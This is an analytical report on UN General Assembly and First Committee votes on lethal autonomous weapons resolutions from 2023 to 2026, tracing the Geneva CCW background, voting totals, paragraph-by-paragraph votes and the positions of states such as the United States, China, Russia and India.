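# How States Vote on Autonomous Weapons in the UN General Assembly, and What the Votes Show

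## How autonomous weapons moved from the Geneva convention to the General Assembly

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon whose sensors and software determine where, when and against what it uses force, without further human action once a person has activated it. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2024) that some such systems have existed for years, but within narrow limits on their type, where they operate and how long they run. Newer technology is loosening those limits. Critics call the weapons killer robots, while UN documents use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems.

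Since 2023, the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, has voted each year on a resolution about autonomous weapons. Before that, states discussed the subject almost entirely in a smaller forum in Geneva, and much of the disagreement over the votes stems from how that forum makes decisions.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty in force since 1983 that now has 128 states parties. It restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately through protocols, each a separate agreement on one kind of weapon or hazard, such as landmines. A state that wants a CCW treaty on autonomous weapons is therefore asking for a new protocol. In 2013 the parties agreed only to ask the chair to hold informal talks among experts on the questions that new technology raises in this area, according to Digital Watch's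 *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Talks began in May 2014, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties, has led them.

The group's best-known product is a list of 11 guiding principles from 2019. Among other things, they affirm that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The group never agreed on whether existing law is enough or states need new binding rules. It also could not agree on the scope of its subject. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most delegations replied that a weapon that does not kill can still break the law.

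### Consensus, and a mandate that failed

CCW meetings decide by consensus. A 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One party can therefore block a proposal even if the other 127 favour it. The rule also applies to the expert group's mandate. When the mandate runs out, all the parties have to agree on what the group may do next, so a single state can keep it from ever starting to negotiate.

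In December 2021, the group's term was ending, and a review conference, which the CCW holds every five years, was about to decide on the next one. The group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had circulated a draft report that included a new mandate. Its aim was to "negotiate an instrument", according to *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty. Several delegations wanted the draft to specify a legally binding instrument. The United States worried that the word "instrument" already suggested a binding one, and Russia wanted simply to renew the old mandate. On the last day, the substance was removed from the report, leaving no recommendation on a mandate, and the chair issued the removed material as a summary under his own name.

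The review conference then adopted a compromise that delegations had negotiated in private. The conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, protested in a joint statement that those who invoke consensus to protect their positions "should do so responsibly and seldom".

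Accounts differ on which states blocked the stronger text. Bruun writes that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. Boulanin's chapter on the following year, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular". Stop Killer Robots named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. These lists don't necessarily conflict, since states objected to different parts of the draft and with different force. But decisions by consensus produce no list of which states were for or against a text, so outsiders have to rely on people who were in the room. The later votes in New York are worth studying in large part because they recorded each state's position.

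The group made little progress in 2022 either. In March, weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let the group meet formally, saying that sanctions kept its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the session's five days before the chair made the session informal. In July the group adopted a report, but only after cutting most of its substance. The only next step it could agree on was to "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

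### The road to New York

By then campaigners were arguing openly for another forum. Human Rights Watch pointed to three treaties that states had negotiated after losing patience with consensus: the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). States negotiated the first two outside the UN. The third began in the General Assembly, where 123 states voted in 2016 to convene a negotiating conference. The conference adopted the treaty the next year with one vote against, which would have been enough to block it in the CCW, and one abstention.

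Austria took a more cautious route. At the 2021 review conference it had called for "urgent negotiations on prohibitions", and afterwards its delegation said the CCW "does not emerge stronger" from the meeting, according to InDepthNews' *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* (2021). But in October 2022 it brought only a statement to New York, which it read on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. In the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the signatories noted growing agreement on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. They referred to "internationally agreed rules and limits" without saying whether these should be binding, and they still looked to the Geneva group for an outcome.

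The drafters deliberately kept the statement vague, leaving contentious issues aside to give it broad appeal, according to *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, a comment by the British campaign group Article 36. This worked to the extent that the United States and the United Kingdom signed, although both had opposed a binding protocol only ten months earlier. China, Russia, India and Israel did not sign. Boulanin reads the statement as a sign that even some major military powers would accept work on specific norms, but says it was not immediately intended to start a process outside the CCW.

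Calls for a treaty grew during 2023. In February more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries asked for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and in September 15 Caribbean states adopted their own declaration. On 5 October UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), published a joint appeal. The ICRC's *Joint call* (2023) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it asked for limits on their targets and force, and on where, when and for how long the weapons operate, along with human supervision and a way to switch them off. Guterres and Spoljaric wanted governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. In August 2026 they were still asking for negotiations to begin, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules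 on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Austria's first draft resolution came before the First Committee that same autumn as A/C.1/78/L.56. According to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), a cross-regional group of states developed the text through consultations in Geneva and New York, and 43 states, including Austria, sponsored it. Only 36 of the 70 states that had signed the previous year's statement were sponsors. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Australia were among the signatories that did not sponsor the draft. The other seven sponsors had not signed the statement, and four of them were Caribbean Community members: Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Belize and Trinidad and Tobago. The draft asked for little beyond a report by the Secretary-General on states' views and a place on the next year's agenda, and it did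 not call for negotiations.

One argument for bringing the matter to the Assembly is that more states can take part. All 193 UN members vote there and none has a veto, whereas at least 65 of them are not parties to the CCW. Indonesia and Argentina gave this as a reason for supporting the draft, and Brazil hoped that the Geneva group would benefit from the "fresher views of a wider audience". Another argument is that the Assembly can take up ethics, human rights law, proliferation and the risk of an arms race, which Human Rights Watch says the Geneva talks had neglected. Austria presented the Assembly as a supplement to the Geneva talks. Its disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, told Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that the expert group must move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible and that other forums were needed "in addition to this" to build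 momentum.

Russia's delegate told the committee that the draft sought to undermine what states had built under the CCW. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports Russia's argument that the expert group is working successfully and is the only suitable forum, because it includes the key states that do research in the field and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence. Russia said that moving the subject elsewhere would fragment the discussion. It also said that existing law needs no adaptation, and it opposed any binding instrument.

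Part of Russia's objection is serious, because rules that the main military powers reject may do little to restrain the weapons those powers build. China, Russia and the United States have all stayed outside the mine and cluster munition treaties. The United States also voiced concern about a parallel process, though it voted for the draft. Russia's claim that the group was working successfully is harder to credit, because Russia had held up the group's formal session in March 2022. The draft also did not take the subject away from Geneva. Its first operative paragraph asked states to address the problem "in particular through" the expert group, and no state, including Russia, voted against that paragraph. The committee's vote plainly did not stop the CCW parties from agreeing on a somewhat stronger mandate for the group about two weeks later, on 17 November 2023, though it is hard to say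 whether the vote prompted them.

### From draft to resolution

One or more states draft a resolution, consult others on it and collect sponsors. They submit it to the UN Secretariat, which gives it a symbol. In the symbol A/C.1/78/L.56, A stands for the Assembly, C.1 for the First Committee, 78 for the session, and L.56 for the draft's number in the committee's series. Under the committee chapter of the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, delegations should normally have the text at least a day before they discuss or vote on it.

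Many drafts never come to a vote. The First Committee approved a general draft on the CCW without a vote on the same morning it took up L.56. A recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice, takes place when a delegation asks for one. Delegations may explain their votes before or after voting, but sponsors may not explain a vote on their own proposal.

Any delegation may also ask for a separate vote on part of a draft. If another delegation objects, the committee first votes on whether to divide the text. The committee then votes on the approved parts as a whole, but if it has rejected every operative paragraph, the entire draft is rejected. The committee held 11 separate votes on L.56, covering seven preambular paragraphs (which give reasons) and all four operative ones (which request or decide something). It kept all 11 paragraphs and approved the whole draft on 1 November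 2023.

The committee reports the drafts it approves to the plenary, the full Assembly, which votes again some weeks later. A draft becomes a resolution only if it passes this second vote. The same states sit in the committee and the plenary, but the results can differ because governments change their minds and delegations miss meetings. The Assembly adopted L.56 as resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023.

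A draft resolution needs only a simple majority in the committee. For votes in the plenary, the plenary chapter of the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* requires two thirds for "important questions", which include recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security, and a simple majority for the rest. It is arguable whether a text on autonomous weapons is an important question, but this made no difference in 2023, because the resolution received 152 votes in favour and 4 against, and two thirds would have been 104.

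Both thresholds count only members "present and voting", meaning those that vote yes or no, so a draft with ten votes in favour, five against and 150 abstentions would pass. Abstaining and not voting both leave the result unchanged, but they are recorded differently. A state that abstains has taken part, and it appears in the published list as abstaining. A state that does not vote may have stayed away on purpose, had nobody in its seat, or lost its vote over unpaid dues, and the list does not show which. In the December 2023 vote, 11 states abstained and 26 did not vote.

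Even a unanimous resolution would not oblige any state to give up a weapon. The UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their dealings with one another, as the Institute of International Law (1987), a body of legal scholars, concluded. The Assembly can make recommendations and direct work within the UN, such as a report by the Secretary-General. It can also call a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for nuclear weapons. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away from those talks.

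## How states voted from 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly did not convene a treaty conference in any of its first three resolutions on autonomous weapons. In resolution 78/241 (2023), it asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views. He was also to consult international organisations and civil society, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy.

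Resolution 79/62 (2024) added consultations in New York during 2025. Stop Killer Robots welcomed them in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* as the first talks on the subject to include all states. The 2024 resolution was also the longest of the three. It had at least 12 operative paragraphs, judging by the separate votes listed in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, while the 2023 and 2025 resolutions had four each.

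In resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly returned to the CCW talks in Geneva. The CCW parties are to work towards completing the draft elements that the Group of Governmental Experts is preparing, "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution sets no date for those negotiations and leaves open whether the instrument should be legally binding. The Assembly notes the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument without endorsing it, and encourages "further exchanges" among states but convenes none. Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that most governments want to start negotiating a treaty urgently and that the text does not reflect this.

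A government could therefore vote yes in all three years without committing itself to a treaty or to a date for negotiating one. Sponsoring a draft is a stronger sign of support, and far fewer states have done it. Besides Austria, 42 states sponsored the 2023 draft. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 27 sponsors for the 2024 draft, and Stop Killer Robots counted 30 for the 2025 draft, of which Belgium was the only NATO member.

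### Totals and names

The table gives each result as yes-no-abstain, followed by the number of the 193 members that did not vote.

| Year and resolution | First Committee | Not voting | Plenary | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164-5-8 (1 November) | 16 | 152-4-11 (22 December) | 26 |
| 2024 (79/62) | 161-3-13 (5 November) | 16 | 166-3-15 (2 December) | 9 |
| 2025 (80/57) | 156-5-8 (6 November) | 24 | 164-6-7 (1 December) | 16 |
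| 2026 (draft) | 163 in favour (October) | – | No vote by 2 November | – |

The 2026 figure comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It covers only yes votes, so it doesn't show how many states opposed the draft or abstained, or which ones. The plenary stage was still to come at the beginning of November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), noted this about another draft, which the committee had approved on 29 October.

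Official lists show how individual states voted in the earlier years. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) record every state's vote in the first two plenaries. For 2025, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records every state's vote in the committee, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that opposed the text or abstained in the plenary.

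| Vote | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary, December 2023 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Plenary, December 2024 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | As in 2023: China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye. Newly abstaining: Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Ukraine |
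| First Committee, November 2025 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| Plenary, December 2025 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

In the three plenary votes, 26 states voted no or abstained at least once. Only eight did so every time: Belarus, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The number of states voting no or abstaining rose from 15 in 2023 to 18 in 2024, then fell to 13 in 2025. The 2025 vote still had the most no votes, and the states withholding support now included the United States.

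Human Rights Watch (2024) observed that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, none of which supported the 2023 resolution, were investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons. Their interest in the weapons can't fully explain why they withheld support, because the United States and the United Kingdom also invest in the technology and both voted yes in 2023.

### What attendance does to the totals

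Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, compares the 166 yes votes of December 2024 with the 152 of the year before. The increase of 14 may not mean that support grew, because the number of states not voting fell from 26 to 9 over the same period. In the First Committee, where 177 states took part in both years, the yes count fell slightly, from 164 to 161.

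Of the 26 states that did not vote in the 2023 plenary roll call, 18 voted or abstained in 2024. Seventeen voted yes, including the Bahamas, Liberia, Malawi and Samoa, and Fiji abstained. Four other states switched to yes from a no or an abstention: Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates. Seven switched from yes to abstaining: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine.

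That gives 152 + 17 + 4 − 7 = 166 yes votes. The increase came entirely from the 17 previously absent states. Without their votes, the yes count would have been 149, three lower than in 2023.

A state's absence from a vote is weak evidence of its government's views. Belize and Antigua and Barbuda both sponsored the 2023 draft but did not vote on it in the plenary. The date may have reduced turnout, since the vote took place on the last Friday before Christmas. More states voted in the next two plenary votes, which were each held on the first Monday in December.

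In 2025, by contrast, lower attendance hid a small rise in support. The draft received 156 yes votes in committee that November, ten fewer than the previous December's 166, but 14 of those 166 states, including Bolivia, Madagascar and Tajikistan, did not vote there. Among the states that took part both times, the yes count rose from 152 to 155. Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania moved from abstaining to yes, while the United States moved from yes to no, and Argentina and Burundi from yes to abstaining. Three of the draft's sponsors, Cabo Verde, Tonga and Venezuela, were among the 24 states that did not vote.

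*Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists that committee result alongside the plenary vote of 164-6-7. The same 13 states voted no or abstained both times, and only Burundi changed its vote, from an abstention to a no. The eight additional yes votes must therefore have come from states that did not vote in the committee.

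The share of participating states that voted yes is a better measure than the raw count. It stayed between 90% and 93% in all six votes from 2023 to 2025, so overall support hardly changed, even though individual states moved in both directions. The committee's 163 yes votes in October 2026 are consistent with this stability. The total was seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023, and higher turnout could account for the whole increase since 2025.

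### The United States, China, Russia and India

| State | Plenary, December 2023 | Plenary, December 2024 | First Committee, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes |

The United States, China and Russia repeated their 2025 committee votes in the plenary that December, and India did not vote against the text or abstain there. The 2026 total does not show whether any of the four has since changed its vote.

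The United States made the most consequential change of the period. It signed Austria's joint statement in 2022 and supported the first two resolutions, but voted against the third in the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency. It did so even though the third resolution asked for less new activity in New York than the second had a year earlier.

The United States also hardened its position on other disarmament texts. It abstained in 2024 on the Assembly's annual resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and voted against the resolution in 2025. In the December 2025 plenary it voted against a resolution on AI in the military domain, which passed 167-5-5, and another on keeping human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. On 29 October 2026 it cast the only vote against a draft on the illicit trade in small arms, which the Assembly had adopted without a vote each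 year from 2022 to 2025, as 日本時事新聞 reported. Its vote against the text on autonomous weapons may therefore reflect a general change in how Washington treats UN disarmament resolutions as much as any new view of the weapons.

Russia has opposed every resolution on the subject, and China has abstained each time. The UN's online catalogue nevertheless lists both countries among 12 "additional sponsors" of resolution 80/57, which is very probably a clerical mistake. For the sponsors, the entry cites the record of the 51st plenary meeting, but the Assembly voted on the resolution at the 52nd. Neither country is among the sponsors on the draft that the UN General Assembly circulated in October 2025, or in the longer list that Stop Killer Robots published after the committee vote. Russia also voted against the resolution, which a sponsor would be very unlikely to do.

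India moved the furthest towards the majority, voting no in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting yes in 2025. The 2025 resolution set up no further talks in New York and placed the work in Geneva, which could help explain the yes vote. The same reasoning does not explain the change in 2024, when the Assembly was taking on more of the subject than it had the year before.

### Other states that changed their votes

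Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso all have military governments that have grown close to Russia, but they have not consistently voted with it. In 2023 Mali voted no and Niger abstained, possibly out of loyalty to Moscow, but Burkina Faso voted yes. In 2024 all three supported the resolution while Russia still opposed it, and they voted yes again in the committee in 2025.

The largest group of states to change their votes together was in eastern Europe. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted yes in 2023 and abstained in 2024. The Baltic states and Romania returned to yes in November 2025. Ukraine was fighting a war in which drones play a large part, and the other five are NATO members that border Ukraine, Russia or both. The war may have influenced these votes, but it does not by itself explain why they changed, because it was under way during all three.

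The content of the resolutions fits the timing better. These states abstained in the year when the Assembly set up consultations in New York, and four of them voted yes again when it convened no further consultations. Poland abstained again in both 2025 votes. Ukraine did not vote in the committee in 2025. It neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in the plenary, so it either voted yes there or did not vote.

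Türkiye abstained every time. In 2025, however, both Türkiye and Poland sponsored the broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which provides for informal exchanges among states in Geneva. Both governments were therefore willing to discuss military AI at the UN, and their difficulty seems to be with something more specific to the autonomous weapons text.

The Gulf states have not voted as a bloc either. Saudi Arabia abstained every time, as did Iran, across the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates abstained in 2023 but voted yes in the 2024 plenary and the 2025 committee. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar voted yes in all three of those votes.

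A few states have moved away from the majority. North Korea abstained in 2023 and has voted no since. Israel abstained twice before voting no in 2025. Nicaragua supported the first resolution and abstained on the next two. Argentina supported the first two and abstained on the third. Like the United States, it also went from abstaining on the Middle East resolution in 2024 to voting no in 2025.

Burundi's position shifted further than Argentina's, and in less time. It voted yes in 2023 and 2024, abstained in the committee on 6 November 2025 and voted no in the plenary on 1 December. That day it also voted against the resolutions on military AI and on AI in nuclear command, as did the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea.

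## What paragraph votes and stated reasons reveal about the coalitions

A government that dislikes one sentence of a draft can vote against that sentence and still support the rest. In 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia asked for separate votes on parts of the autonomous weapons text, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegations voted on eleven paragraphs, first in committee and again in the plenary, where the whole text then passed with 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions.

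Four of the eleven paragraphs divided states the most. The table gives the plenary results. The names of the states come from the UN General Assembly's committee roll calls, which had the same numbers of no votes and abstentions on these paragraphs, except for one fewer abstention in committee on operative paragraph 3.

| Paragraph | Plenary result | Against in committee | Abstaining in committee |
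|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 10: the Secretary-General's call for a treaty | 140-3-14 | Israel, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, China, Iran, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, North Korea, Paraguay, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye |
| Preambular 12: the 2025 consultations in New York | 141-1-15 | United States | Argentina, Belarus, China, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, North Korea, Paraguay, Poland, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
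| Operative 3: completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 138-5-14 | Argentina, Belarus, Israel, Russia, United States | China, India, Iran, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, North Korea, Paraguay, Romania, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye |
| Operative 4: a place on the next year's agenda | 145-4-8 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Israel, Paraguay, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

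None of the other seven paragraphs drew more than two no votes or ten abstentions. One affirms that international law applies to these weapons, and another lists dangers such as an arms race and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. No delegation asked for a separate vote on the paragraph about the human role in the use of force, so any objections to it went unrecorded.

### How much dissent the total hides

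Operative paragraph 3 received 138 yes votes in the plenary, 26 fewer than the whole text. Lower turnout accounts for 20 of the 26, since 177 states voted on the whole text and only 157 on the paragraph. The other six are explained by a rise in no votes and abstentions, from 13 to 19 combined.

The committee's roll calls show that 15 states, including Benin, Kenya, Mali, Rwanda and Vanuatu, voted yes on the whole text without voting on operative paragraph 3. Fourteen of them took no part in any of the eleven paragraph votes, so they were unlikely to be avoiding paragraph 3 in particular. Vanuatu was also a sponsor of the draft. Turnout for paragraph votes fell just as far on other texts. In the plenary, 177 states voted on the resolution about AI in the military domain as a whole, and 157 voted on its operative paragraph 9.

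Of the 156 states that voted yes in the committee, none voted against any paragraph, and only eight abstained on one or more: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. Nicaragua and Poland abstained on the whole text but voted for operative paragraph 3.

The pattern was similar in 2024, when delegations voted separately on 19 paragraphs. Operative paragraph 9 had the least support, at 134-3-21 in the plenary results that Reaching Critical Will lists. It received 32 fewer yes votes than the whole text, but 26 fewer states voted, and votes against and abstentions together rose by six, the same increase as in 2025. There were 19 to 21 abstentions on each of operative paragraphs 7 to 11, which probably set up the New York consultations, the main addition that year. One state voted against operative paragraph 1 in 2024, but none did in 2023 or 2025.

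Few states that voted yes overall, then, objected to a particular paragraph. But a state can vote for a paragraph and still have reservations about it, and the explanations of vote are a better guide to those.

### The treaty advocates

The 2025 draft had eleven main sponsors: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Cuba was among the other sponsors, although Boulanin had named it as one of the states behind the failure of a stronger mandate in 2021. Cuba may have blocked the 2021 text because it considered the text too weak rather than too strong.

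Sponsors are not allowed to explain their votes on their own proposal, but several argued against consensus the same afternoon, during votes on another text. That text concerned the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva that also decides by consensus. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record, Ireland complained that the conference had been unable to negotiate for almost 30 years. New Zealand blamed a consensus requirement that applies even to procedure. Austria said the body could not be "held hostage by consensus, interpreted as a veto".

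One could reply that the expert group on autonomous weapons was not stuck in the same way, since both the United Kingdom and China praised its recent progress. In November 2025 the group still had two formal sessions left, so neither side could point to a final result.

The advocates also can't assume that everyone who votes with them would join a negotiation outside the CCW. Egypt and Pakistan voted for all four contested paragraphs. Yet two days earlier both had abstained on the resolution about the cluster munitions treaty, and in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) both object that states concluded that treaty outside the UN. Pakistan called this a matter of principle, especially for arms control. The two governments might accept a negotiation convened by the General Assembly, but probably not an independent process like the one that produced the mine ban.

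### Yes voters who want to stay in Geneva

On 4 November the United Kingdom spoke for itself and 14 other states: Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, South Korea, Sweden and Türkiye. They welcomed the resolution's support for the expert group, but insisted that any future negotiations take place within the CCW and that nobody prejudge the outcome. They argued mainly that the group offered the best opportunity for progress that could win "universal acceptance by states".

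Such acceptance matters if rules are to restrain the main military powers, but the consensus rule meant to secure it also lets a single state block any result. The United Kingdom invited countries outside the CCW to join it or attend as observers. This addresses the complaint that the forum is too small, but not the complaint about the veto.

The 15 states agreed on a statement and then voted in three different ways:

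- Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom supported all eleven paragraphs and the whole text.
- Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and South Korea supported the whole text but abstained on operative paragraph 3 and on the Secretary-General's call for a treaty.
- Poland and Türkiye abstained on the whole text.

Japan and South Korea had difficulty with language pointing towards negotiations, but not with the New York consultations, since they voted for the paragraph that mentions those consultations. South Korea was also co-leading the resolution on military AI with the Netherlands, and that resolution proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Introducing the text, the Dutch delegate said "we do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). South Korea seems comfortable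 with open-ended talks of that kind but wary of talks likely to end in a treaty.

Poland's objections were almost the reverse. It voted for operative paragraph 3, on completing the elements with a view to negotiations. It abstained on four paragraphs about what the UN does outside the CCW: those that recall the Assembly's earlier resolutions, note the Secretary-General's call, mention the New York consultations and put the subject on the next agenda. Türkiye abstained on all eleven paragraphs, so its exact objection is harder to identify.

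India is among the yes voters that prefer Geneva as the forum, though it did not join the British statement. Its delegate thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, called the CCW the appropriate forum, and stressed that the CCW group's mandate is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". India said it abstained on the paragraph about international law because human rights law is not the First Committee's business. It gave no reason for abstaining on operative paragraphs 1 and 3, but the reference to future negotiations in paragraph 3 is hard to reconcile with its reading of the mandate. India moved from no to yes over two years, but it has not endorsed that reference, which matters most to the treaty advocates.

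### The states near Russia

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, and none explained its vote individually. The United States spoke for a group of states that year, and the United Kingdom did so in 2025.

Their statements on landmines in 2025 suggest a possible motive. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were leaving the mine ban treaty, and all cited Russia's war against Ukraine. Lithuania, which had also left the cluster munitions treaty, said it could not accept "unilateral constraints that would undermine its self-defense". These governments may regret having given up landmines while Russia kept them, and so be wary of giving up another weapon.

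This can only be part of the explanation. Estonia was leaving the mine ban for the same reasons as its neighbours, yet it voted for all eleven paragraphs on autonomous weapons. So did Finland, which was also leaving and shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia. The draft would not have constrained any of them, and a treaty negotiated by consensus in the CCW would need Russia's agreement. That may be why these governments find the subject easier to accept when discussion stays in the CCW.

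### China and the other abstainers

China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on the whole text and on every paragraph. After the vote, China gave two reasons for abstaining.

The first reason concerns the forum. China said it takes the legal, security and humanitarian challenges seriously and supports strengthening the existing legal framework. It considers the CCW the right place to do that because states have already reached agreement there, notably on the 11 guiding principles. For China, the priority is to concentrate on the CCW's expert group and avoid disrupting it.

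China's second reason is the scope of the text, which in its view ignores lethality and does not distinguish lethal autonomous weapons from autonomous weapons in general. China says states should first agree on the defining characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons and then negotiate a legally binding instrument on that basis.

China has a point about the wording, because the title refers to lethal systems but the paragraphs on international law and on security risks, as the secretary read them out before the vote, refer only to "autonomous weapons systems". Iran abstained on similar grounds, saying that the draft did not define its subject clearly and that widening it caused serious concern. But most delegations had already pointed out in Geneva that a weapon need not kill to break the law. Settling the definition first would also be difficult in practice, because under consensus any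 state that dislikes the coming treaty can withhold agreement on what it covers.

China says it wants a binding treaty, while the United Kingdom, which voted yes throughout, says only that nobody should prejudge the outcome. Ranking states by their votes would therefore put the two in the wrong order on support for a treaty. The significance of China's stated support depends on how narrowly it would define autonomous weapons, which it did not specify in its explanation in New York.

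Neither Saudi Arabia nor Argentina explained its vote. Argentina abstained on the whole text but voted against operative paragraph 3, which places it closer to the opponents than its final vote suggests.

### The opponents

The states that voted no in the committee objected to different things, as the four major powers' votes on the paragraphs show.

| State | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
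| United States | Preambular 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9; operative 1 | Preambular 10, 12; operative 3, 4 | None |
| Russia | None | Preambular 1, 8, 10; operative 3, 4 | Preambular 2, 3, 4, 9, 12; operative 1 |
| China | None | None | All eleven |
| India | Preambular 1, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10, 12; operative 4 | None | Preambular 2; operative 1, 3 |

Russia disputes much of the content as well as the procedure. It repeated that existing law is sufficient and that the CCW is the only suitable forum, and complained that the sponsors describe only risks. It argued that autonomous weapons can be more effective than weapons with human operators and can make errors less likely. It rejected ethical requirements as subjective and opposed letting campaigners, academics and companies take part on an equal footing with states. It saw no value in the New York consultations, which, according to UN Transcripts, it described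 as a repetition of familiar positions by a limited number of states.

If a machine distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than a frightened conscript does, banning it could lead to more deaths. But the two-tier approach would not ban every autonomous weapon, and the 2025 resolution prohibits nothing. Russia's claim that human rights law applies only in peacetime is weaker than this argument about accuracy. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the main treaty on civil and political rights still applies in wartime, although states may suspend some of its provisions in an emergency. Russia abstained on the paragraph that affirms human rights law, and no state voted against it.

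Russia's best argument is against operative paragraph 3. The CCW parties told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. Russia argues that the paragraph predetermines the result and rewrites the mandate by adding that the work should lead to negotiations. Israel made the same objection, saying talks on a legal framework are "clearly not the mandate of the current group". Israel's votes closely match its explanation, since it voted against only operative paragraph 3 and the paragraph on the Secretary-General's call.

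The sponsors' text goes further than the mandate, but it can't change the mandate, because only the CCW parties can do that. The text also leaves open whether negotiations would produce a treaty or something weaker. Eight of the states that joined the British statement, which quoted the same mandate, saw no contradiction and voted for the paragraph, as did Poland.

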